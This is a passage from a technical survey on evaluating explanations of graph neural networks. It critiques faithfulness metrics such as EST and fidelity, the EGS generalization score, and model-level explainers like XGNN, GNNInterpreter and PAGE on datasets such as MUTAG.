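The matching rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. Four explainers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match on one dataset would occur by chance 4% of the time. Three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the same four explainers appear each time, and CF² always comes first. It was designed to find subgraphs that are both sufficient and necessary, which is what F_NS measures. On Tree-Cycles, all four explainers have a PN of 100%, so their ranking depends entirely on sufficiency.

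The choice of datasets is a bigger limitation. In all three, the motif is closely tied to the label, and the networks were about 98% accurate. Mutag₀ contains only molecules that obey the rule. If a network relies on the motif, a good explanation will match the reference and also do well in deletion tests, so the two scores should agree. They should disagree when the network relies on something else, which is when people would most need the deletion score. A correlation on these three datasets can't show how the deletion score would perform in that case.

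### Unfaithful explanations that pass the tests

Testing a faithfulness score properly requires explanations known to be wrong, which a good score should reject. Azzolin and colleagues got such explanations from the self-explaining networks described in the first section, which they had trained to highlight irrelevant nodes.

They also proved that several architectures can reach the lowest possible loss by using irrelevant nodes, like the green and violet nodes, as a code for the class, provided that every graph contains one such node for each class. Training therefore doesn't push the model to replace the code with a real explanation.

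Azzolin and colleagues tested each score with up to 50 altered versions of every graph and counted how many explanations the score rejected. The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range over the three architectures. The digits are images of handwritten numbers converted into graphs, and the reviews are sentences labelled by sentiment. The swap test replaces everything outside the explanation with material from another graph. Azzolin and colleagues proposed the score in the last row.

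| Score | Coloured graphs | Digits | MUTAG | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fidelity+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust fidelity, sufficiency | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap test | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Robust fidelity misses almost everything on the coloured graphs because it only removes edges. The label depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones, so the network can predict it without using edges. Fidelity− fails because the network selects the green node unless blue nodes outnumber red ones. If the test keeps only the green node, there are no blue or red nodes, so the network selects green again and the prediction stays the same.

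The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) covers more possibilities. It considers every graph G′ that contains the explanation R and is itself part of the original graph G, and takes the largest change in the output:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(f(G), f(G′)),

where d measures the distance between two outputs. If R really determines the prediction, nothing that happens to the rest of the graph should matter. For the green node, one only has to remove enough red nodes to leave blue in the majority, and the prediction changes. There are far too many possible graphs to try them all, which is why EST catches only about half of the bad explanations on the coloured graphs. With a larger budget, the share rises to about 65%.

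EST can reject a faithful explanation because some of its altered graphs are out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to trust a misleading explanation. EST also can't detect padding. An explanation that includes the whole graph always passes, because there is nothing left to alter. In one of their experiments with ordinary training, the GSAT architecture returned entire review graphs as explanations, and EST rejected none of them.

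EST did identify some unfaithful explanations that arose without manipulation. On the digits, GSAT usually highlighted the digit itself, and EST rejected 2% of its explanations. SMGNN, another self-explaining architecture, highlighted background pixels. EST rejected over 99% of its explanations, although the network classified 87% of the images correctly. Explanations built into a network therefore still need testing, and passing a single deletion test is weak evidence that they are faithful.

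### Judging explanations by how well they generalise

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose replacing deletion with a test of usefulness. They reason that the true cause of a label remains predictive when other properties of the data change, so an explanation that captures the cause should help a network perform better on unfamiliar graphs.

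Their procedure trains a second network with guidance from the explanations. For each explainer, it finds the connected subgraph that appears most often in the explanations and marks every node that belongs to a copy of it. During training, a penalty discourages the network from responding to unmarked nodes. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which guidance improves performance on graphs unlike the training data:

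EGS = 100 × (guided performance − ordinary performance) / ordinary performance

If guidance raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77, EGS is 10.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. They divided each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the others. In the synthetic datasets, they made negative graphs by removing one edge from each triangle or pentagon, so the two classes are otherwise very similar. Their "MUTAG" has 4,592 molecules, which differs from the sizes listed in the previous section.

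All 32 reported scores for a graph attention network guided by the reference explanations were positive, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58. But Zhang and colleagues report the highest score from the three test quarters. If guidance had no effect and the three results varied independently around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight. The improvements are probably overstated, and small ones may be noise. Another architecture, GIN, did worse with guidance in two of the four cases on the fluoride-carbonyl molecules.

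The results for actual explainers depend heavily on how the procedure extracts subgraphs. On the triangle dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero. Their most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. The procedure then marked every node as important, so there was nothing to penalize and the guided network was the same as the ordinary one. These zeros therefore don't measure the quality of the original explanations. On MUTAG, most explainers scored above zero but well below the reference.

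Even with a better extraction step, EGS would measure whether an explanation identifies the cause of the label, which may not be what the explained network relied on. If a network trained on Spurious-Motif recognised wheels instead of houses, a faithful explainer would highlight the wheel. Guiding a second network towards wheels would make it generalise worse, so the faithful explanation would get a negative score.

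## Producing a model-level explanation and scoring it by class score

Because a model-level explainer has no input graph to cut a piece from, most methods build an artificial graph that the network assigns with high confidence to the class being explained. Others search the training data for a pattern that typical members of the class share.

For image classifiers, researchers often start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient ascent until the class score is high. Yuan and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for graphs because an edge is either present or absent, so it can't be adjusted gradually. Gradient ascent also can't take account of rules such as how many bonds an atom can form.

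### XGNN: adding one edge at a time

XGNN avoids this problem by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The GNN being explained stays fixed, and a second network, the generator, learns to build graphs for it.

- The state is the graph built so far. It starts as a single node, such as a carbon atom.
- An action adds one edge. The edge starts at a node already in the graph and ends either at another such node or at a new node of any available type.
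- The policy is the generator, which gives each possible starting node a probability and then does the same for the end node.
- The reward depends on the explained network's output and on a few rules.

For a step that produces the graph G′, the reward is

R = [p(G′) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ × [average of p − 1/ℓ over completed graphs] + λ₂ × (rule penalty)

where p is the probability of the target class and ℓ is the number of classes. Subtracting 1/ℓ makes the first term negative when the probability is below chance. For the second term, the generator completes G′ several times (ten in the experiments), and XGNN scores the results.

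The second term lets XGNN accept a step that helps only after later steps. Suppose there are two classes, λ₁ is 1, and adding an atom lowers p to 0.4. If the completed graphs average 0.9, the reward is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, and XGNN keeps the atom. If they average only 0.45, the reward is −0.15, and XGNN undoes the step. Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

The rules allow only one edge between two nodes and limit the size of the graph. For molecules, an atom can't have more neighbours than its valency, the number of bonds it can form. Breaking a rule on MUTAG sets the whole reward to −1. But these rules exclude few impossible molecules. Carbon has a valency of four, so five carbon atoms all bonded to one another would pass, although no stable molecule has that structure. XGNN also ignores bond types, so its valency check counts a double bond as a single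 bond.

### GNNInterpreter: making edges adjustable

GNNInterpreter, the method of Wang and Shen, returns to gradient ascent and replaces the hand-written rules with a measure of similarity to real graphs. It maximises

L(G) = s(G) + μ × cos(h(G), h̄)

where s(G) is the raw class score, h(G) is the graph's embedding, and h̄ is the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Wang and Shen set μ to 10 for MUTAG and to 1 for their other datasets.

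The cosine can't exceed 1, but the raw score has no fixed upper limit. With μ = 1, a graph with a raw score of 5 and a cosine of 0 gets a higher total than one with a raw score of 3.5 and a cosine of 1. The similarity term therefore discourages unrealistic graphs but doesn't rule them out.

To make gradient ascent possible, GNNInterpreter optimises the probability of each edge instead of the edge itself:

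1. Give every pair of nodes a number ω, which sets the probability of an edge between them to θ = 1/(1 + e^(−ω)).
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute a soft edge, a = sigmoid((ω + log(u/(1 − u)))/τ), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
3. Run the network on the soft graph, multiplying each message by the value of its edge.
4. Average L over ten such samples and shift every ω in the direction that increases it.
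5. When L stops improving, draw a definite graph in which each edge exists with probability θ.

The temperature τ controls how close the soft edges are to 0 or 1. Wang and Shen use 0.2. If ω = 0, an edge has a probability of one half, and a draw of u = 0.7 gives a soft edge of 0.99, while u = 0.4 gives 0.12. At a temperature of 1, the values would be 0.70 and 0.40, much farther from the 0 or 1 of a real edge. With τ = 0.2, raising ω to 1 changes the soft edge for u = 0.4 from 0.12 to 0.95. The soft edge changes smoothly with ω, so it has a gradient with respect to ω. GNNInterpreter treats node types in the same way, with a probability for each type.

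A penalty applies when the expected number of edges exceeds a budget, because otherwise the graph could keep growing by repeating a pattern that raises the score. Another term favors connected graphs. On MUTAG, GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class, and XGNN took 128 seconds.

### PAGE: patterns from real graphs

In *PAGE*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2022) object that XGNN needs a reward tailored to each domain and uses one black box to explain another. Their alternative assumes that the pattern already exists in the training graphs.

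PAGE first collects the embeddings of all the graphs that the network assigns to the class and clusters them, because a class may have more than one typical pattern. Shin and colleagues use two clusters and take the three graphs nearest the centre of each.

PAGE then looks for a subgraph that the three graphs share. It takes one node from each graph and, to decide whether the three correspond, multiplies their representations entry by entry and adds up the products. The representations (2, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) score 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, while (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1) score 0. Three matching negative entries would lower the score because their product is negative, so this measure best suits representations without negative numbers, such as ReLU outputs.

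PAGE starts from a high-scoring triple and repeatedly moves to the best-matching triple among the neighbours until the subgraph reaches a set size. This produces three versions of the subgraph, one from each graph. PAGE runs the network on all three and keeps the one with the highest class probability. It repeats the search from five starting points and again keeps the best result.

Every pattern that PAGE returns is a piece of a real graph, which rules out the strangest results. However, the graphs may share a subgraph that the network does not use. PAGE finds 15 candidates by looking for shared subgraphs, and it uses the class probability only to choose among them.

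### Three ways to get more realistic graphs

Later generators mostly try to stop the search from ending at graphs unlike the training data. *D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. It adds noise to the training graphs by randomly adding and removing edges, then trains a network to restore the originals. To explain a class, it starts with a random graph and uses the network to generate a set of candidates. It keeps the candidate with the highest class probability, adds slightly less noise than before, and repeats. The class score still guides the search, but it only chooses among graphs generated by the network, which tend to resemble the training data.

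The resulting graphs were less dense than XGNN's. For a network trained on MUTAG, D4Explainer's six-atom graphs had about five bonds on average and XGNN's had about ten, judging by the densities that Chen and colleagues report. They directly tested similarity to the data for D4Explainer's counterfactual explanations (altered graphs that change a prediction), but not for its model-level ones. A six-atom graph is also much smaller than most molecules, even if its bonds look normal.

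Yu and Gao (2024), in *MAGE*, address a different failure, which is that XGNN and GNNInterpreter rarely produce valid rings. XGNN has to build a ring atom by atom, passing through incomplete structures on the way. MAGE uses whole chemical motifs as its building blocks:

1. Cut the training molecules at the bonds that join parts such as rings, and collect the pieces as motifs.
2. For each molecule, learn how much weight each motif's embedding needs for the combination to give the same prediction as the whole molecule.
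3. Score each motif for a class by combining these weights with the predicted class probabilities, and keep the motifs above a cut-off.
4. Train a generator to arrange the motifs in a tree.
5. Assemble the tree into a molecule, discarding combinations that are chemically infeasible and preferring those with a high class probability.

The graphs are therefore valid by design, so MAGE can't show a trigger that chemistry rules out, even if the network responds to it strongly.

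Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) found in *GIN-Graph* that meaningless graphs can still meet both of GNNInterpreter's criteria. They show two examples for the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG. In one, nearly every pair of nodes is joined by an edge, and the other is close to a simple path. Both have a class probability of nearly 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9.

GIN-Graph trains a generator against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated graphs from real ones. The generator learns to fool the discriminator while also getting a high class probability from the explained GNN. Yue and colleagues then filter the results with a validation score,

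v = ∛(s × p × d), with d = exp(−(x − m)²/(2σ²)),

where s is the cosine similarity, p is the class probability and x is the number of edges per node. The mean and standard deviation of x among real graphs of the class are m and σ. Taking the cube root of a product means that one very low value is enough to ruin the score.

For non-mutagens, m is 1.12 and σ is 0.044. A path of ten atoms has 0.9 edges per atom, five standard deviations below m, so with s = 0.9 and p = 1 its validation score is about 0.015. This low score is intended, but a benzene ring alone has one edge per atom and can't score above 0.29, and a lone nitro group scores practically zero. The validation score is thus higher for graphs that resemble whole molecules than for the small motifs that a classifier may actually detect.

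Yue and colleagues acknowledge that explanations come in different sizes and measure this with granularity,

k = 1 − min(1, b/a),

where b is the number of nodes in the explanation and a is the average in the dataset. A three-atom group has a granularity of 0.83 if the average molecule has 18 atoms. To get small motifs, GIN-Graph first prunes the training graphs by repeatedly deleting random nodes. According to the paper, a deletion succeeds if it lowers the class probability. This looks like a slip, since the aim is to keep the parts that matter for the prediction.

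### What the methods drew for MUTAG

The XGNN and GNNInterpreter papers both list an average of 17.93 atoms per molecule for MUTAG, which matches the set of 188 nitro compounds.

For the mutagenic class, XGNN grew graphs from a carbon atom, and these often contained carbon rings and NO₂. Yuan and colleagues judged this consistent with chemistry. They also noted that MUTAG has no ground truth for explanations and that the graphs may not be real compounds. Chlorine was common in the graphs for the non-mutagenic class, and combinations of chlorine, bromine and fluorine always led to a non-mutagenic prediction.

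Yuan and colleagues then limited the graphs to five atoms and varied the starting atom. XGNN always found a graph that the network classified as mutagenic, and some of these graphs contained chlorine. They suggest that this is a limitation of the network, which might need more emphasis on chlorine in training. A simpler explanation is that chlorine was never decisive and the first set of drawings was misleading.

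GNNInterpreter's drawing for mutagens has five NO₂ groups, and its drawing for non-mutagens has no oxygen. Wang and Shen see a perfect match with the background knowledge that mutagens tend to have more NO₂, and they consider XGNN's drawing, which has one NO₂, less accurate. The match is weaker than it looks, because the non-mutagens in this set are also nitro compounds, so they contain oxygen. The drawing without oxygen resembles none of them, even though the similarity term had a weight of 10.

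The table shows the average class probability of 1,000 graphs from each source, all measured on Wang and Shen's network.

| Source of the graphs | Mutagen | Non-mutagen |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 0.068 | 0.932 |
| XGNN | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| GNNInterpreter | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The random-graph row is the most informative. For mutagens, both explainers found something that random graphs lack. This network classifies almost any graph as a non-mutagen by default, so a score of 1.000 for that class means very little.

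Wang and Shen also checked whether NO₂ drives the prediction. They attached five three-atom groups to each of 1,000 small random graphs and varied how many of the groups were NO₂.

| NO₂ groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "mutagen" | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.241 | 0.600 | 0.929 |

This is much better evidence than the drawing, but it doesn't quite show that the network counts NO₂ groups. The network averages over atoms, and the test increased both the number of groups and their share of the atoms. If the score depends on the share, one NO₂ in a small graph could be enough, which would explain how XGNN's graphs reached 0.986. In that case, the drawing with five groups would be no more accurate than the drawing with one.

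On the larger set of 4,337 molecules, Shin and colleagues found that PAGE returned both carbon rings and NO₂, while XGNN returned only NO₂. They count the rings as part of the correct answer, so PAGE scores 0.91 for accuracy and XGNN scores 0.69. But the network's test performance was only 0.72, so it may not have learned that answer. Carbon rings are also common in both classes, so three mutagens are likely to share one whether or not the network uses it.

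Yue and colleagues hoped to see both NO₂ and NH₂ in the drawings for mutagens, but neither GIN-Graph nor GNNInterpreter produced both. They generated 1,000 graphs with GIN-Graph and tried 1,000 combinations of settings for GNNInterpreter, then picked the best graphs by eye, using what they knew about the dataset. Drawings chosen this way don't show what a typical run produces. Selection also strongly affects the validation scores. GNNInterpreter's ten best graphs for mutagens averaged 0.912, but its hundred best averaged only 0.417. GIN-Graph's averages were 0.984 and 0.876, but its training rewards similarity to real graphs, which the validation score also measures.

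### Why a high class score proves little

The class score is the most common numerical test of these methods. In *GNNAnatomy*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) criticise the field for evaluating most model-level explanations only by the network's prediction probability.

The basic problem is that the scoring is circular. XGNN, GNNInterpreter and GIN-Graph train on the class score, and the other three methods use it to choose among candidates, so a high score shows that the search succeeded. D4Explainer's average probability on MUTAG, with 20 candidates per step and six atoms, was 0.524 after 10 steps, 0.812 after 50 and 0.832 after 100. The network was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from searching longer.

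Yu and Gao provide the clearest evidence that a graph can have a high class score and still be chemically invalid. They ran three explainers on a network trained on the 4,337 molecules and measured what share of the generated graphs were chemically valid.

| Explainer | Mutagen: probability | Mutagen: valid | Non-mutagen: probability | Non-mutagen: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.899 | 34% | 0.983 | 25% |
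| GNNInterpreter | 0.854 | 11% | 0.994 | 21% |
| MAGE | 0.998 | 100% | 0.994 | 100% |

For non-mutagens, graphs from GNNInterpreter and MAGE have the same class probability, but 79% of GNNInterpreter's graphs are impossible molecules. If both columns describe the same graphs, the impossible ones must have an average class probability of at least 0.992, so the class score didn't separate them from the valid ones.

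XGNN's validity figures are less certain because it doesn't generate bond types, so Yu and Gao had to fill in a default. MAGE discards infeasible combinations, so its 100% validity isn't an independent success. High validity also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a generator that returned random real molecules would score 100% too.

Even among possible graphs, the class score can't show which feature matters. For the class "triangle", the three-node network from the first section gives a probability of 0.999 to four nodes that are all joined to one another, so a search limited to four nodes would return that graph. The network gives the same probability to a graph with no triangles, made of six nodes in two groups of three, with each node joined to all three nodes in the other group. Someone who saw only the first graph would notice its triangles and wrongly conclude that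 the network detects them.

Comparisons between different kinds of explainer are even less meaningful. Yu and Gao report that GNNExplainer's subgraphs had an average class probability of about 0.83, compared with 0.99 for MAGE, and conclude that the model-level approach is better. But GNNExplainer has to explain a given molecule using parts of that molecule, while MAGE can build whatever scores highest. If the network gives a molecule a class probability of only 0.8, a good explanation needn't score any higher.

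Focusing on confidence can also make a model-level explanation unrepresentative. Lu and colleagues point out that graphs with maximum confidence reflect patterns the network has learned fully, and may leave out the patterns it uses for graphs it classifies with less confidence. They also object to giving one explanation for a class whose graphs differ in structure. PAGE's clusters partly address the second objection.

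Shin and colleagues tried to make the class score more informative by comparing it across networks. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the training labels and checked whether an explanation's class probability rose with the network's accuracy. On MUTAG, the rank correlation was 0.44 for PAGE and 0.25 for XGNN. A high correlation is harder to achieve by searching longer than a high class score is. However, a network trained on cleaner labels may simply give more confident outputs, so a positive correlation doesn't show that the network relies on the pattern in the explanation.

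### What an impossible graph can still reveal

Wang and Shen argue that nobody knows which features the network learned, so comparing an explanation with a reference would only test it against someone's guess. The class score comes directly from the network, and if it is close to 1, they say, the graph must contain what the network has learned to detect. The class score also doesn't penalise an explanation for showing only one of several sufficient patterns, as a comparison with a planted subgraph would.

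On this view, an odd-looking graph can be more useful than a sensible one because it reveals a flaw that test accuracy doesn't show. The four fully joined nodes above are a poor picture of a triangle, but they might prompt someone to ask whether the network merely counts neighbours. Wang and Shen followed up several of their odd graphs by building new ones to test for the suspected flaw, and the network misclassified many of them.

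This defence is correct that the graph triggers the class. It is most convincing for someone who wants to know how the network could go wrong on unusual inputs. A trigger that can't occur is less useful to a chemist who will only give the network real molecules.

Wang and Shen themselves don't judge explanations by class score alone. When they removed the similarity term from GNNInterpreter, the graphs for the mutagenic class reached much higher raw scores but no longer contained NO₂. They rejected these graphs as too far from the real data to give meaningful insight, even though the graphs were better explanations by class score.

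The experiment also makes it unclear why the published drawing contains NO₂. The average embedding comes from nitro compounds, so it could put NO₂ in the drawing even if other structures raised the class score more. The evidence for NO₂ is therefore mainly the test in which adding nitro groups raised the probability, and the drawing's score adds almost nothing to it.

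## Why a model-level explanation has no answer key

Since a high class score proves little, an alternative is to compare a model-level explanation with the correct one, as benchmarks do for instance-level explanations. Lv and Chen (2023), in *On Data-Aware Global Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, rule this out because ground truth is too scarce, and Saha and Bandyopadhyay rule it out because nobody can observe the motifs that a classifier relies on. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), however, include agreement with a ground truth among their scores for model-level explanations in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, though they concede that ground truth is often unavailable or incomplete.

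A correct answer exists, because a trained network gives a definite output for every graph. For the three-node network from the first section, we can write it down. The network outputs "triangle" when the average over all nodes of max(0, number of neighbours − 1.5) exceeds 1/3. That formula is a complete and faithful model-level explanation, but it isn't a drawing of a motif. Nobody knows how to extract an explanation this short from a network with thousands of weights.

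### From one graph to every graph

Checking an instance-level explanation against a reference means comparing two sets of edges from the same graph. But a model-level explanation is a claim about every graph the model would put in a given class, including ones nobody has collected.

The same pattern can be right as an explanation of one prediction and wrong as an explanation of a whole class. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer returned a carbon ring with an NO₂ group, which has a class probability of 0.99998 for "mutagenic". Lv and Chen found this pattern in 91.2% of the mutagens, so it may well be the relevant part of any one of them. But they also found it in 84.1% of the non-mutagens, so "molecules with this pattern are mutagens" is a poor description of the class.

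Deletion tests are often impossible too, because generated patterns rarely occur as exact subgraphs of any graph in the class, as Saha and Bandyopadhyay point out. For example, one XGNN drawing for MUTAG contains oxygen atoms with four and six neighbours, while real oxygen normally forms two bonds. Unlike generators, PAGE takes its patterns from real graphs, so one could delete a pattern wherever it occurs. However, the test would leave out all members of the class that lack the pattern.

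Model-level explanations also allow fewer checks. Instance-level methods produce one explanation per node or graph, while model-level methods produce one per class, as *GnnXemplar* (2025) explains to participants in a user study. BA-2Motifs therefore has 1,000 reference explanations for single predictions but only two for classes. If an explainer succeeds on 750 of the 1,000 graphs, its success rate is known to within about three percentage points. With two classes, the only possible results are 0%, 50% and 100%. Running the explainer again with a new seed produces another explanation but doesn't add another class to test.

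This contrast is smaller than it appears, because the 1,000 references are copies of the same two motifs. If the network detects triangles instead of houses, all 500 house references are wrong. Researchers can also get more class-level checks by building more datasets, each with its own rule.

### A star or a lollipop

The right explanation of a class may involve more than one motif. In Saha and Bandyopadhyay's MixedShapes dataset, every graph of one class contains either stars (a centre joined to several leaves) or lollipops (a clique with a tail), but never both. An explanation of this class could be a star, two drawings with one motif each, or one graph that contains both motifs.

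Suppose each motif adds 6 to the class score, the offset is −3, and the other class always scores 0. The table shows each explanation's class probability and what the explanation implies on its most natural reading.

| Explanation | Class probability | Natural reading | Graph with only a star | Graph with only a lollipop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star | 0.953 | contains a star | in the class | not in the class |
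| Two drawings, a star and a lollipop | 0.953 each | contains either | in the class | in the class |
| One graph with both motifs | 0.9999 | contains both | not in the class | not in the class |

Only the pair is correct, but the graph with both motifs has the highest class probability. A search for the highest-scoring graph would therefore wrongly suggest that the class requires both motifs, when either is enough. Saha and Bandyopadhyay didn't test such a graph, but their network adds the node representations before a linear layer, so evidence from two separate motifs would accumulate in much the same way. They compared a set of stars with a set containing both kinds of motif, and the average class scores were similar.

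Two motifs drawn side by side also leave their relationship unclear. Either motif might be enough, both might be needed, or one might matter for some graphs and the other for the rest. Saha and Bandyopadhyay describe the missing information as a membership function, which specifies which motifs the model uses for each graph, but nobody can observe this function.

### Counts

In RedBlueNodes, a dataset from *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, each node is red or blue, and the task is to predict which colour is more common. A model-level explainer might draw five blue nodes for the class "blue", and that graph would probably get a class score near the maximum. At least four rules are consistent with the drawing, and they classify other graphs differently.

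| Possible rule for "blue" | 5 blue, 0 red (the drawing) | 10 blue, 12 red | 10 blue, 8 red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a blue node | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains at least five blue nodes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains no red node | yes | no | no |
| Contains more blue nodes than red | yes | no | yes |

Some count rules are easier to draw. If a class requires at least five nitro groups, a drawing with five of them is correct, provided the reader knows the number matters. But the drawing could contain more groups than the rule requires. In Wang and Shen's Cyclicity dataset, each graph in the class "red cyclic" has exactly one cycle, and all its edges are red. GNNInterpreter drew several red cycles for this class because more cycles made the network more confident. A reader could easily conclude that the class requires several.

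A class can also depend only on a graph's size. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, a GNN can perfectly classify AIDS, a dataset of molecules, using a simple rule about the number of nodes. Any graph of the right size would then get a high score, whatever its atoms and bonds.

### Absences

A drawn motif normally means that graphs containing it belong to the class. On that reading, adding nodes and edges to such a graph can never take it out of the class, because the motif is still there. But if a class consists of graphs without rings, adding one edge to a tree creates a ring and removes the graph from the class. No list of motifs read this way can express a rule that requires something to be absent.

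Explainers still produce drawings for these classes. XGNN's drawings for "acyclic" correctly contain no rings, but they also lack many other things, and they don't show which absence matters. Comparing them with the drawings for "cyclic" helps because those always contain rings. With more than two classes, comparison is harder because each drawing differs from the others in several ways.

Collecting instance-level explanations from the whole class doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves this with two simple classifiers:

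- One answers "yes" if the graph has at least one edge.
- The other answers "yes" if every node has at least one neighbour.

For any graph where both classifiers output "yes", any single edge is a smallest subgraph that preserves that output. The two classifiers therefore have identical explanations on every such graph, and pooling these explanations gives identical model-level explanations, even though the classifiers give different outputs for a graph with one edge and one isolated node. Larger explanations can distinguish the classifiers, because an explanation that guarantees every node has a neighbour needs enough edges to touch every node, so it grows with the graph.

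Logical formulas avoid the limits of drawings. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLGExplainer, which groups instance-level explanations into concepts such as "house" and combines these with "and", "or" and "not". *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) also allows rules that require a concept to be absent. An answer key for such methods would have to be a formula, and several formulas can be equally correct. For example, "no house" and "no triangle" describe the same graphs in BA-2Motifs.

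### Using the label rule as the key

The makers of a synthetic dataset know the rule behind its labels, but not which rule a network learned from them. A model-level explanation is meant to find the learned rule. Scoring it against the label rule is circular because it assumes that the network learned that rule.

Yuan and colleagues tested XGNN on Is_Acyclic, a dataset of graphs labeled by whether they contain cycles. They considered the ground truth available for this dataset. XGNN's drawings matched it, so they concluded that the network very likely detects circular structures.

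However, the network may have learned to use the average number of neighbours per node instead of looking for cycles. A connected graph contains a cycle exactly when this average is at least two. The network could have learned this rule because Yuan and colleagues gave it each node's number of neighbours as the input feature, and it averages over the nodes before classifying. XGNN only builds connected graphs, so any drawing with an average of two or more would contain a cycle and match the key, whichever rule the network had learned.

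When Yuan and colleagues limited the drawings to three nodes, the best one for "cyclic" had a probability of only 0.754. That graph must be the triangle, which is cyclic but has an average degree of exactly two, the lowest a connected cyclic graph can have. The low probability fits the average-degree explanation better, but it is only weak evidence because the training graphs had 28 nodes on average and a triangle is unlike most of them.

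High test accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Wang and Shen trained another network on Is_Acyclic, and it classified every test graph correctly. They also ran it on 1,000 random Gabriel graphs, which join two randomly placed nodes if the circle with that pair as its diameter contains no other node. Gabriel graphs of this size almost always contain cycles, yet the network gave "acyclic" an average probability of 0.857. A faithful explainer could therefore draw a graph full of cycles for "acyclic", and the drawing would be wrong under the label rule.

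In the GLGExplainer experiments, the rule that defines the labels conflicts with the rule the network follows. In the BAMultiShapes dataset, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of three motifs (house, grid and wheel). Azzolin and colleagues found that their network also assigned every training graph with all three motifs to class 1. GLGExplainer's formula for class 1 included graphs with all three motifs, so it correctly described how the network treats them, although it contradicted their labels.

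The circularity goes away if separate experiments show that a network follows the label rule, because that rule is then a legitimate answer key for testing explainers on this network. Proszewska and Siddharth justify their accuracy score by saying that it ensures an accurate picture of the model's global decision-making logic, which is true only under this condition. Such a test can help someone choose an explainer, but it can't replace an audit of a new network, whose rule is still unknown.

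### Instance-level keys are borrowed too

The points about the label rule also apply to planted subgraphs, which come from the same rule. For example, *DT+GNN* (2022) builds a GNN out of decision trees, so people can read what the network has learned. On graphs with either a house or a cycle, the network learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses", like the hypothetical classifier A described earlier.

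On a version of Tree-Cycles, DT+GNN identified cycle nodes by checking whether their neighbours have two neighbours each, so the correct explanation for a node is its neighbours' neighbours, not the whole cycle. An ordinary GNN may not learn the same rules.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that a known correct explanation is rare outside synthetic settings, whether the explanation concerns one prediction or the whole model. For real data, the difference between the two kinds of explanation in this respect is therefore one of degree.

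But an exhaustive search is feasible for one house graph in BA-2Motifs. Someone could run the network on all 67 million subsets of its edges and find out which subgraphs guarantee the prediction, without relying on the dataset's makers for an answer, although many of these inputs would be out of distribution. A claim about all graphs with 25 nodes covers 2³⁰⁰ graphs, because 25 nodes allow 300 possible edges. Even if graphs that differ only in the numbering of their nodes count as one, at least 10⁶⁵ remain. No computer can check them all, so any test of a model-level explanation has to rely on a sample of graphs or on some knowledge of the network's structure.

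### Can a model-level explanation reveal a default class?

Wang and Shen argue that when a network assigns a default class, every instance-level method fails to explain it faithfully, while a model-level method can explain it and diagnose the problem.

They are right about explainers that must return a subgraph of a fixed size, since these highlight something even if nothing in the graph counted in favour of the class. An explainer that can return an empty graph, as in the earlier example of the three-node path, doesn't have this problem. But one empty graph doesn't show whether the same is true of the other graphs in the class, so someone would have to look at many such explanations to recognise that the class is the model's default.

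A model-level drawing doesn't show this directly either. Wang and Shen saw no special pattern in GNNInterpreter's drawing for non-mutagens, so they suspected a default class. But any drawing has to contain some atoms and bonds, and the reader has to guess that none of them matter. To confirm their suspicion, they needed the separate experiment described earlier, which added nitro groups. The drawing was useful because it prompted that experiment, but someone could also have run the network on random graphs without an explainer.

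A model-level explanation can even hide the fact that a class is the network's default. One of Saha and Bandyopadhyay's networks recognised a class by the absence of three other motifs, so random graphs scored highly for it. Anyone judging by class score alone would have mistaken those random graphs for the pattern that defines the class.

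## Testing model-level explanations on data with a planted class rule

In most tests of model-level explainers on synthetic data, researchers write a class rule, generate graphs that follow it, train a network until it hardly makes a mistake, and check whether the explainer returns the rule. This check relies on the network having learned the rule, which a simple rule and near-perfect accuracy make more likely but can't guarantee. Even if the network did learn the rule, the explainer may have found the planted pattern from the data alone.

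### Graphs with and without cycles

In Yuan and colleagues' Is_Acyclic dataset, the cyclic class consists of grids, simple cycles, wheels and circular ladders (two rings joined by rungs). The acyclic class consists of stars, paths and two kinds of tree. Yuan and colleagues report that their network classified 97.8% of the training graphs correctly, but they give no test accuracy. As described earlier, XGNN's drawings matched the class rule.

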